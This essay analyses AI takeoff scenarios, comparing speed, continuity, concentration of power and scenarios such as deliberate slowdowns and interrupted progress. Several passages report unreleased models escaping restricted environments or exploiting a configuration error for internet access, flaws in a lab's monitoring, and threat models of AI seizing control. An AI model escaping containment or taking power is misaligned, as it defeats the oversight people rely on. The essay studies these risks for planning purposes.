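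| CAIS | Could follow any path | Groups of task-bounded systems outperform single agents with the same computing budget | Firms buy many specialised services, and people still set the goals |
| No takeoff: plateau | Falls below the old pace even though compute keeps growing | Rivals catch up as the leaders stall | Firms go on finding uses for existing models |
| No takeoff: steady progress | Stays near 2 or falls back towards 1, even as the automated share of research rises | No lasting change in the gaps between developers | Gradual growth in use |
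| No takeoff: slow diffusion | Could follow any path | Models improve much faster than the products and organisations that use them | Productivity growth stays close to its earlier trend |

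## The dimensions on which takeoff scenarios differ

Each of the four standard scenarios combines answers to several separate questions. "Fast takeoff", for instance, usually suggests rapid progress, a single winner and an unprepared public, but any of these could happen without the others. *Takeoff*, a chapter of CeSIA's textbook, separates speed, continuity, the similarity of AI systems and the concentration of power. The arguments in earlier sections also depend on whether general ability belongs to one agent or many services, which feedback loop drives progress, and how much outsiders can see.

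| Dimension | One possibility | A contrasting possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI goes from human-level to superintelligent in three weeks | The same change takes fifteen years |
| Continuity | Each new model does about as well as the earlier trend predicted | One model arrives decades ahead of the trend |
| Leading actors | One company gets far ahead of all the others | Five companies stay within months of one another |
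| Similarity | Most AI systems are adapted copies of one model | Developers use different designs, data and training methods |
| Form | One agent with broad goals does every kind of work | Many services each do a bounded task |
| Main loop | AI improves software | AI helps build factories that make more chips |
| Visibility | The public sees only old models | Outside experts test every model as soon as it exists |

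*Takeoff* describes continuity in terms of how surprising progress is, so very fast progress is continuous if it follows a pattern people could have predicted. Ten years of little progress followed by a single breakthrough would be slow and discontinuous.

Whether progress looks continuous also depends on what one measures. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a hypothetical language model whose accuracy on a test rises from 99% to 99.9%, in line with the trend. The older model can do little more than write news articles, but the new one can plan a year ahead and run a company. Economic usefulness therefore jumps enormously, even though test accuracy does not.

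The number of leading actors depends on who counts as an actor. If four rival companies in one country were far ahead of everyone else, no company would dominate, but their country might.

### Similar systems or different ones

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, introduced the similarity dimension in 2020 and called it "homogeneity". He expected advanced AI systems to be very similar. Training a system costs far more than running it, so most organisations would buy or adapt an existing one. Rivals who trained their own would copy a method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. And if AI helped to build its successors, they would probably inherit many of its properties.

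AI systems could be alike at any takeoff speed and with any number of companies. Hubinger thought it quite plausible that many organisations would take part in a slow, continuous takeoff, all using systems with basically the same structure and goals. If so, either nearly all the systems would pursue the goals people intended or nearly all of them would not. *Takeoff* compares this to planting a single crop variety, which is easier to manage but leaves every field vulnerable to the same disease.

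Critics replied that systems can be similar in one way and different in another. Two services may share an algorithm but undergo further training on different data, which could change their goals as well as their skills. Even exact copies can come into conflict if they serve different owners. So it helps to specify whether systems share their design, training data, goals or flaws.

### The four scenarios compared

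Issa Rice's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* compares the scenarios on four questions: whether the world changes a lot before AI reaches a critical level, whether there is an intelligence explosion, whether one project suddenly has much better AI than everyone else combined, and whether one project can get massively ahead. These questions are a good starting point, but several of its answers need correcting.

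The question about a sudden lead combines continuity with the number of actors. A breakthrough that every company learned about at once would be a discontinuity without a single leader. The table also lists "No?" for whether CAIS includes an intelligence explosion, but Drexler didn't commit to a speed and called automated AI research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. The entry for Christiano's scenario, that the world changes a lot beforehand, matches his 2018 view better than his 2026 forecast.

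Rice's table has no row for "no takeoff", but *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a sceptic who expects no intelligence explosion, no sudden jump in AI capabilities, no dominant AI system, and an economy that takes years or longer to double.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | CAIS | No takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to months | Years or longer | Left open | No transition, or change at an ordinary pace |
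| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes for Christiano, no for Hanson | Possible across the whole collection of services | No |
| Continuity | Often a jump, but not necessarily | Continuous | Left open | Usually continuous |
| Leading actors | One | Several | Left open, though Drexler pictured many developers | Usually several |
| Similarity | Left open | Left open | Low in Drexler's 2019 picture, higher now that services share models | Left open |
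| Form | Usually one agent, perhaps in many copies | Left open | Services | Left open |
| Main loop | Software | Software, chips and investment together | Services that build better services | None strong enough to keep progress accelerating |
| Visibility | Low until late | High, because weaker AI changes the economy first | Left open | Left open |

Many cells are marked "left open", so two people can both expect a slow takeoff and still disagree about most of what would happen in it. Christiano and Hanson, for example, disagree about whether there would be an intelligence explosion.

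### How the dimensions affect one another

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a graphical model of the debate, a diagram in which boxes stand for uncertain claims and arrows show which claims affect the probability of others. It has three main groups of inputs:

- how hard it is to improve intelligence, judged partly from evolution and earlier technologies;
- whether, when and by what method people build AI that can do almost all economically relevant information work, either as one system or as many together;
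- whether much more hardware is available at that point than the AI needs.

The model has four outputs: whether there is an intelligence explosion, whether AI abilities jump without self-improvement, how fast the economy grows once the technology matures, and whether powerful AI is spread among many systems or concentrated in a few.

One path through the diagram leads to a single dominant project:

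1. AI research feeds on itself for long enough to produce an intelligence explosion.
2. The economy grows faster and faster along with AI.
3. Projects gain more by using discoveries themselves than by selling them, so they keep more secrets. Rivals also struggle to catch up, because research at the frontier speeds up more than the rest of society does.
4. Powerful AI is therefore more likely to end up in one project.

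The last step isn't certain, since all the projects could speed up equally. A slow takeoff could also produce a single leader if one project made a jump in ability first, or if it used its profits to buy so much hardware that nobody else could keep up.

The arrows carry information in both directions. Suppose an explosion has a 50% chance, and that one project comes to dominate in 60% of cases with an explosion and 20% of cases without one. The overall chance of a dominant project is then 40%. Somebody who learned only that one project had come to dominate should raise the chance that an explosion had happened from 50% to 75%. (These percentages are invented.)

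The model can also produce extremely fast growth without an intelligence explosion. In that case, it estimates the new growth rate mainly from the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which by themselves suggest that output might double in days or weeks, and then adjusts for how hard AI is to improve. But the model assumes that intelligence, ability and economic usefulness roughly rise together, and its outputs don't include similarity or visibility, so it can't fully represent a laboratory that makes rapid progress in secret.

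### A gradual takeoff with one winner

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff could still give one actor a decisive strategic advantage. He thought a 30-year lead in technology was plausibly enough to dominate the world during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI brings similar changes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that size are reasonably common today, so an actor could gain the advantage without a sudden jump, as long as it kept its lead.

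*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) withdrew the argument that staying ahead would be fairly easy. ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage.) That argument rested on confusing the number of ideas a leader has and its rivals lack with the time the rivals need to catch up. Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 a year, which puts them three years behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rivals can find those 300 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

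Kokotajlo compares AI projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents the case where every project keeps all its ideas secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, a strong wind is pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

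Kokotajlo still thinks a single winner is possible. If one company did 30% of the strategically important research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years, he thinks that would probably be enough for it to win. The company might take control of a government by using its technology for lobbying and activism, without having to defeat one in a war. The leader would also benefit if research sped up more than spying and leaks did, though he isn't sure this would outweigh the shrinking lead.

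Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead in this way, but doubted that a company could. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a note on Rice's wiki, suggests this is because the runners-up would have AI almost as good as the leader's and could fight back fairly effectively.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country could gain such an advantage through economic growth alone. At present, growth is roughly exponential, so two countries growing at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots let a country turn output into more labour, its growth rate might rise with its size. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

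Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of world output and all other countries, trading as one bloc, start with 40. With k = 0.001, they initially grow at about 6% and 4% a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
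| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader's output grows continuously, but its share rises from 60% to almost 100%. The equation would give infinite output about two months later, so physical limits would have to slow growth by then.

The leader must start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the remaining countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter, but Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise its share above half.

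The bigger obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world is that other countries can copy its technology. American AI companies, for example, would have strong reasons to sell their services to a German factory, which might then build advanced robots in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Most economists, however, don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

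### Fast progress in the laboratory, slow change outside

A laboratory could also build far better AI every few months while hospitals, factories and government offices hardly changed, because AI research and the wider economy have different bottlenecks. The laboratory needs chips and successful experiments, while a hospital needs approval, training and new ways of working to use the AI well. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* allows that politics and regulation could slow economic growth, or even cause periods of stagnation, while AI progress accelerated.

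The laboratory may also keep its best models for its own research, or withhold them for fear that rivals would learn from them. Outsiders then need its cooperation to study those models, as METR did when it studied Anthropic's unreleased models in 2026.

Secrecy can make smooth progress look like a jump. Suppose a company's best model improves by two points a month on some index, but the company releases a model only every nine months. The public sees no change for nine months and then an 18-point rise. If the rate of progress doubled just after a release, the public might not find out until the next one.

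This combination is harder to maintain if progress depends on more chips. A company that sells little needs patient investors or a government to pay for them, and new factories and power stations are hard to hide. Secrecy is easier if the loop runs mainly through software on existing chips, although employees could still leak information.

### A fast takeoff made of services

A collection of services could improve as quickly as a single agent that rewrites its own code, which is what people often associate with fast takeoff. Suppose ten services each work on a different part of AI development, such as training data, network design or testing, and each makes its part 7% more efficient in one month. If the gains multiply, the whole process becomes about twice as efficient (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97). The services can then use the improved process to make further gains.

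*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives a related example in which AI systems design better hardware, the hardware runs more AI systems, and those systems improve the hardware again. The systems' combined ability could explode even if a single system with a fixed amount of hardware never became much more capable.

A takeoff driven by hardware would take years if each improvement had to wait for a new chip factory. A takeoff lasting months would have to come mainly from software improvements, and AI services would need to pass work to one another without waiting long for human approval. A sudden takeoff could also begin if somebody found a better way to coordinate existing agents, as in the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

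This scenario leaves open who would be in charge. If one company owned all ten services, it could pull far ahead of everyone else, but if ten companies sold them on an open market, every developer might speed up together.

### Counting the combinations

Morphological analysis is a systematic way to search for scenarios like these. An analyst lists the possible values of each dimension, forms every combination and removes the self-contradictory ones. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the 1940s.

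A small example uses five dimensions with two values each:

- speed: months or years;
- main loop: software or chip production;
- leading actors: one or several;
- form: an agent or services;
- visibility before superintelligence: low or high.

Five dimensions with two values each give 32 combinations. Chip production can't drive a takeoff lasting months if factories take years to build, which rules out eight combinations. It also can't drive a low-visibility takeoff if people notice the factories, which rules out eight as well. Four combinations are in both groups, so 12 are ruled out in total and 20 remain.

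The standard fast takeoff is one of the 20 combinations, with a timescale of months, a software loop, one actor, an agent and low visibility. Slow takeoff covers four, because it doesn't specify the loop or the form. CAIS covers the ten in which AI takes the form of services, two of which also count as slow takeoff. Together the three names cover 13 combinations and leave seven unnamed. The unnamed ones include a takeoff over years that one actor dominates, and a takeoff over months in which several companies build agents in secret. "No takeoff" isn't in the grid because every combination includes a takeoff.

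The count doesn't measure how likely each combination is, and it depends on the rules. For example, Forethought thinks physical infrastructure might eventually double in weeks. If that were possible early in a takeoff, chip production could drive a takeoff lasting months after all.

*Definitions for Conditions* lists 48 values on 15 dimensions, including who develops the AI, where they are and how strong international governance is. These values form about 34 million combinations, far too many to read. But an analyst can check whether each pair of values is compatible, which takes only 1,074 judgements. For example, AI staying roughly as capable as today's is incompatible with current methods scaling up to AGI, and ruling out this pair removes about 2.8 million combinations.

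The method can also miss an important scenario if the list leaves out a value. *Definitions for Conditions* includes a hard takeoff under capability, but the fastest takeoff speed it lists is "many months to years". Anyone applying the rules strictly would exclude every takeoff lasting days or weeks.

### Larsen's case against "fast" and "slow"

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff" are poor concepts. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether output doubles over four years before it doubles over one year. Larsen considers this test arbitrary and sees no reason to group together all the futures that pass it. The terms also make it easy to assume other things without noticing, for instance that a slow takeoff means the public will be alert to the danger or that AI will be easier to make safe.

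Larsen would rather people predict when particular milestones will arrive and how far apart they will be. His examples are automating coding, automating all AI research, automating almost the whole economy, and increasing the Earth's energy output a thousandfold. A forecaster might say that the second milestone will come one year after the first and the third five years after that, which gives others specific numbers to disagree with.

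One reply to Larsen accepts that the names are bad but defends the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress, which has been central to disagreements about AI safety for about a decade. On this view, talking only about dates would turn a debate about how AI works into shallow forecasting.

Dates make predictions easier to check, but they don't show the reasoning behind them. Suppose two forecasters both expect five years between automated AI research and an automated economy. One attributes the delay to a shortage of chips and robots, the other to regulation. If governments removed most of the rules, only the second would have reason to expect an automated economy much sooner.

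## Scenarios outside the standard four

People who argue about the four standard scenarios mostly assume that ordinary AI research is the route to AGI and beyond, that nothing interrupts that research, and that nobody chooses how fast it goes. Some also give advice. For example, Drexler recommends building bounded services, and Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep supervising AI. But this advice is much more about how people build and use AI than about how quickly developers improve it.

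Each scenario below drops one assumption. Three of them each drop a different part of the assumption about ordinary research.

| Scenario | Assumption dropped | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff slowed on purpose | Nobody chooses the speed | Developers accept limits that outsiders can check, or governments gain the power to stop training runs |
| Takeoff interrupted and resumed | Nothing interrupts research | Chip exports from Taiwan fall, or investors stop paying for data centres |
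| Brain emulation first | Machine learning reaches human-level ability first | A working emulation of a mouse's brain |
| Narrow systems decide the outcome | Nothing decisive happens before AGI | One side has a tool that reliably sways voters or disables defences, and rivals can't copy it |
| Industrial takeoff | Better software drives the change | Robots do most of the work of making robots |

### A takeoff slowed on purpose

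A developer can slow itself down by postponing a training run, giving less computing power to research, or waiting before it lets a new model help build the next one. It then risks losing ground to rivals that don't slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed a statement about this problem, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

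The first pauses came soon afterwards, in August, when OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. Now, he argued, an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

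OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again later that month, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the restart date as 1 October, so the pause lasted a month at most. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found.

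Anthropic delayed the start of one large training run from November to January. The run covers pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, for the company's next flagship model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, and may extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough. Smaller research projects continued.

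Amodei announced this on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He also announced an experiment in which Anthropic, after training a model that advances the frontier, will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. He wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. His other legislative proposals include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous models.

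These measures would slow takeoff by very different amounts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated their effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

- The six-week delay to one pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this.
- A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four.
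- A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months.

The pretraining delay has so little effect because other research continues. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. It lengthens what Ord calls the generation time, so even if training became instant, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only about four to six generations a year. But the effect is limited because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait. Lifland's figures are also very uncertain, and he calls some of his assumptions about the longer wait generous, including that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

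Outsiders can't easily check that a company has slowed down. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. The post accepts that the company probably did delay something, because its stock-market prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements there carry legal risk. But new models kept reaching customers in September and November.

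Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. They could confirm whether a run had started, but they might not be able to check everything. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

Governments have done less to control the pace. The White House accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary. In early December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of these commitments limits how quickly a company may improve its models. President Trump opposes broad restrictions, but pressure for regulation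 is likely to grow after the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

The same article describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to agree on limits they won't cross until researchers can better understand and monitor AI. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he hasn't proposed a number. A limit based on perplexity alone would be easy to get around, since further training or better tools can make a model more capable without improving its text predictions much. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, also supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

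Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to show China that it is serious about a deal. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. If he is right, a purely American slowdown can't provide enough time, but it might if a year or two would be enough, as Amodei suggests.

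By either standard, the training pauses and delays of 2026 were short. They show that companies can pause a training run for some weeks, usually after an incident or to improve security, but not that competitors can all stay slow for a year. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and Trump's opposition among the obstacles.

### A takeoff interrupted and resumed

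A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips, and a financial crash could end the investment that pays for data centres. Either would slow AI progress for reasons unrelated to the limits of the technology. When conditions improved, developers could start again with whatever chips and ideas had accumulated in the meantime.

The size of the jump after a break depends on what stopped during it. Suppose that in a normal year the supply of chips for the largest training run doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows sixfold. The table compares the effective compute of the first large run after a two-year break with that of the last one before it.

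| What stops for two years | Growth in chips | Growth in efficiency | First new run compared with the last old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the largest training runs | 4 times | 9 times | 36 times |
| Chip production | None | 9 times | 9 times |
| Chip production, with research at half speed | None | 3 times | 3 times |

Without a break in large training runs, effective compute would also have grown 36-fold in two years, but in smaller steps that people could study along the way. A ban on only large training runs could therefore end in a sudden jump to AI about as powerful as it would have been without the ban. The actual jump would probably be smaller, because some ideas that work in small tests fail in large models. The risk of a jump is still a reason for a deliberate pause to cover research and chips as well, or to end with a gradual increase in the size of runs.

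A crash could also change who leads. A government or a rich company could buy data centres cheaply from bankrupt companies. In one scenario from the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a market correction in 2028 ruins many start-ups, but the largest technology companies survive. The office warns that slower progress could make a later breakthrough more surprising to institutions.

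### Whole brain emulation first

To emulate a particular person's brain on a computer, researchers would need a very fine scan of it, a model of how each kind of cell processes signals, and enough computing power to run the emulation, but they would not need to understand how intelligence works.

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson explores what would happen if emulations, which he calls "ems", arrived before human-level AI. An owner could copy an em of a skilled engineer as many times as the hardware allowed. Hanson expects copies of a few hundred very productive people to do most of the work, wages to fall close to the cost of running an em, and the economy to double about once a month. An em running a thousand times as fast as a person would live through almost three years in a day.

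A nearly finished brain emulation might be useless, so takeoff would start with a sudden increase in the supply of skilled labour once the first one worked. Emulations could then do AI research and perhaps build superintelligence themselves.

Emulation seems unlikely to come first. In 2024, researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also doesn't show how each cell behaves. At the current pace of machine learning, AI is more likely to help people build emulations than the other way round.

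### Narrow systems that decide the outcome early

A system with one powerful ability could determine who controls the later stages of takeoff. This could happen before AGI, which is when the stakes become very high in most takeoff arguments. For example, if a political party used an AI system to persuade 3% of all voters to switch from its opponent, a 52–48 defeat would become a 51–49 victory, and the party could then choose the regulators and write the laws that govern AGI.

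In an account of its scenario methods, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, treats persuasion that changes election outcomes by more than 3% as large-scale misuse. It also lists AI that undermines nuclear deterrence by greatly improving missile defence or shutting down military sites. CFG associates that ability with superintelligence, but a specialised system might be enough.

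Rivals can use similar tools, so the effects may cancel out. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their interests. A narrow system is most likely to be decisive if one side gets it first and uses it to make a change that is hard to reverse, such as rewriting the electoral rules. Many small changes could also weaken human influence without any decisive event, but that is a different danger.

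### Robots and factories that outpace software

In an industrial takeoff, AI directs people and robots to build more robots, factories and power stations, which then help to build still more. This can happen even if software improves only modestly. Suppose AI software becomes eight times as efficient and then reaches a limit, while the stock of robots and factories doubles every year. That stock grows eightfold in three years and about a thousandfold in ten, so most of the later change comes from additional robots and factories rather than better software.

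This scenario overlaps with slow takeoff, in which physical production also matters, but here production is the main source of growth. The leader might also be different than in a software explosion. In the UK scenario with the 2028 market correction, developers turn from pure software to industrial expansion, which favours China because of its energy supply and manufacturing capacity.

Robots would first have to become much more adaptable. In both UK scenarios where progress slows, robots in 2030 still do only specific, repetitive tasks in controlled places such as factories. Building robots also involves mining, transport and repair, and if people still had to do any of this work, it would limit how quickly the rest could grow.

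### Is it worth adding scenarios?

People tend to underrate possibilities that nobody has spelled out. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major causes, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" by much less than they should have. Someone who sees only four takeoff scenarios may likewise underrate the chance that something else will happen.

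An unlikely scenario can also be worth more preparation than a likely one. Suppose preparing for a scenario with a 60% chance would reduce its harm by 1%, while preparing for one with a 5% chance would halve its harm. If the two scenarios would do equal harm and preparing for each costs the same, preparing for the unlikely one is worth about four times as much.

This is close to the advice of Sarma and colleagues at RAND, who think governments should treat AGI forecasts the way defence planners treat contingencies. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, without waiting for everyone to agree on the probability. Sarma and colleagues would choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially those nobody has prepared for. They would also decide in advance which developments should make a government revise its plans, such as AI substantially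 automating more than half of AI research.

A government that considers several futures can look for measures that work in most of them. A law that covers only very large training runs would miss a small but effective persuasion system and do nothing about a robot boom. Protecting AI systems from theft would help in many more cases, though not much with emulation.

One reason not to keep adding scenarios, though, is that detail makes a story feel more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Forecasters gave a higher probability when the question also included a Soviet invasion of Poland, although both events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

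Readers can easily make the same error with vivid AI scenarios. In one ending of CFG's *The future of AI*, a huge training run succeeds, a rival matches it within months, the rival publishes its model, a research group removes the safeguards, and hackers then overwhelm businesses and local governments. Even if each of these five steps had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have only about a 17% chance. The scenario can still be useful for testing a plan, as long as nobody mistakes it for a forecast.

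Analysts could also extend the list indefinitely, because they can combine the five scenarios here or add events such as a pandemic or a solar storm. Studying a scenario such as brain emulation leaves them less time for the ones they think most likely.

A good rule would be to add a scenario to the list if people can explain how it would happen, the existing plan would fail in it, and planners could do something affordable now to help. If it requires the same preparations as a scenario already on the list, planners can combine the two. They can stop adding scenarios once new ones no longer change the plan.

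By this rule, a deliberate slowdown and an interruption belong on the list, since a government needs to know what may happen when either one ends. Including emulation is harder to justify. Checking once a year for major progress in brain scanning would probably be enough.

### Two government-oriented exercises compared

The UK Government Office for Science and CFG both wrote scenarios to help officials test policies. Both started with the kind of grid used earlier to count combinations of takeoff dimensions.

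| | UK government | CFG |
|---|---|---|
| Starting factors | 5 in 2023, expanded to 6 in 2026 | 25, cut to 9 |
| Combinations of two values each | 32 from the original 5 | 512 |
| Left after removing combinations | 13 | 210 under the four published rules |
| Outside advice | More than 70 experts for the original set | 20 experts, none directly from industry |
| Result | 5 scenarios | 5 scenarios with 2 endings each |
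| Probabilities | None | None |

The office's experts voted for the five most varied and informative of the 13 combinations. For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote all the scenarios and treated job losses separately from AI adoption. Two of the new scenarios have slower progress, two have continued progress, and one has a takeoff.

Applying CFG's rules leaves 210 combinations. The organisation then reduced these to about ten stories by judging which mattered most to policymakers. This is a reasonable way to choose scenarios for busy readers, but the final set depends far more on the team's judgement than on the grid.

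One of the rules also removes more than CFG seems to have intended. It excludes any world where there is no international agreement, one developer leads all others by at least a year, and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The last two conditions contradict each other if the leader is American but not if the leader is Chinese, so the rule removes a world in which China has a clear lead.

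Neither set covers all five of the scenarios above. The office left out any intervention by the UK government so that officials could test their own policies against the scenarios. None of its five summaries includes other states or companies deliberately slowing AI progress either. CFG does have such a scenario, in which a major AI incident sharply slows the growth of training. It ends either with development continuing under control or with competition bringing back rapid growth. The real incidents of 2026 led to much shorter pauses.

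Both sets of scenarios include interruptions. The office's scenarios include two market corrections in 2028 and, in one scenario, a conflict that disrupts the chip supply. CFG left a global economic crisis and a crisis over Taiwan out of its nine main factors because it thought they mattered mostly through their effects on other factors. Even so, one of its scenarios includes a looming American recession, and another includes an invasion of Taiwan. The office covers what happens after an interruption mostly in short outlooks for 2040, so it says little about a takeoff that resumes with accumulated chips and ideas.

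Some standard possibilities are missing too. Even the lowest capability score in the UK set describes AI substantially better than today's, so no scenario has progress stopping in 2026. The office also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, which leaves little room for Narayanan and Kapoor's slow diffusion. Its takeoff begins only in 2029, and a policy could pass all five tests and still fail if Christiano's one-year scenario came true. CFG considered a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, but left it out of the main factors. Neither grid includes brain emulation or rapid growth in robots among its factors.

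## How takeoff speed changes the order of risks

The order in which dangers arrive matters because a measure against one can make another worse. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, describes this tension in deciding who may use the best AI models. If only governments and approved companies can use them, terrorists will find it harder to get help with a weapon, but a small group will find it easier to take control of a country. Wide access has the opposite effects.

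### Thresholds and delays

A danger opens when AI becomes capable enough to cause it, and closes when defences catch up. Suppose that AI starts at level 0. It can run devastating cyberattacks at level 10, help a small group create a new virus at level 20, and overpower human control at level 40. Suppose also that people need a year to build each defence and start only when the danger appears. (All these numbers are invented.)

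| Speed of progress | Cyberattacks possible | New viruses possible | AI takeover possible | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 levels a year | Years 1 to 2 | Years 2 to 3 | Years 4 to 5 | Never |
| 10 levels a quarter | Months 3 to 15 | Months 6 to 18 | Months 12 to 24 | For 3 months |
| 10 levels a week | Weeks 1 to 53 | Weeks 2 to 54 | Weeks 4 to 56 | For 49 weeks |

If AI advances ten levels a year, people finish dealing with each danger before the next one begins, but at ten levels a week they face all three at once for most of a year. Two dangers overlap whenever AI gets from one threshold to the next in less time than people need to build a defence against the first danger.

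In this example the dangers open in the same order at every speed. But some harms also take time to build up after AI becomes capable of causing them:

arrival time = ability needed ÷ speed of progress + build-up time

A faster takeoff can reverse the order of the risks. Suppose people could gradually lose their influence to level 10 AI systems over two years, and AI could seize control by force at level 40. If AI starts at level 0 and gains ten levels a year, the gradual loss is complete after three years, a year before AI could seize control. If it gains ten levels a week, AI could seize control after four weeks, about two years before the gradual loss would be complete.

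Defences also differ in how long they take. In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, suggest that attack and defence could keep pace in cybersecurity because both are largely digital. Defence is harder in biology. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

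*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* also expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, since it can find bugs, install updates and watch a small organisation's network around the clock. But attackers may start using AI sooner, and many hospitals and city halls can't afford security staff. The essay's forecast for biology is less certain. It recommends early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines and screening of DNA orders, because refusals by AI models will help only temporarily as freely available models keep improving.

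People can shorten the dangerous period by starting work early. If the work takes a year and they start nine months before the danger begins, they are exposed for only three months.

### Which danger comes first in each scenario

In a fast takeoff, the most capable system stays inside one project, so outsiders have little chance to misuse it. The main early danger is that the project's leaders use the system to seize power, or that the system seizes power itself because it is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). Either takeover could begin with cyberattacks, which need no factories or laboratory experiments, while a new virus would probably take longer. People would hardly have time to start losing influence gradually.

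War could come before any of this, because states can act on what they expect. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which gives rivals a reason to attack or make threats while they still can. Rivals can react only if they know about the explosion, so secrecy may delay a pre-emptive attack, though it also leaves the public unprepared.

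In a slow takeoff, misuse probably comes first, because companies sell capable AI to millions of people long before anyone builds superintelligence. Cyberattacks are likely to come before attacks with biological or nuclear weapons, which also require materials, equipment and a way to avoid detection. Concentration of power could follow as governments adopt AI. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* notes that courts and legislatures have been slower to adapt to AI than the executive branch, and that AI systems serving as officials wouldn't leak an order to pursue a government's opponents or resign over it.

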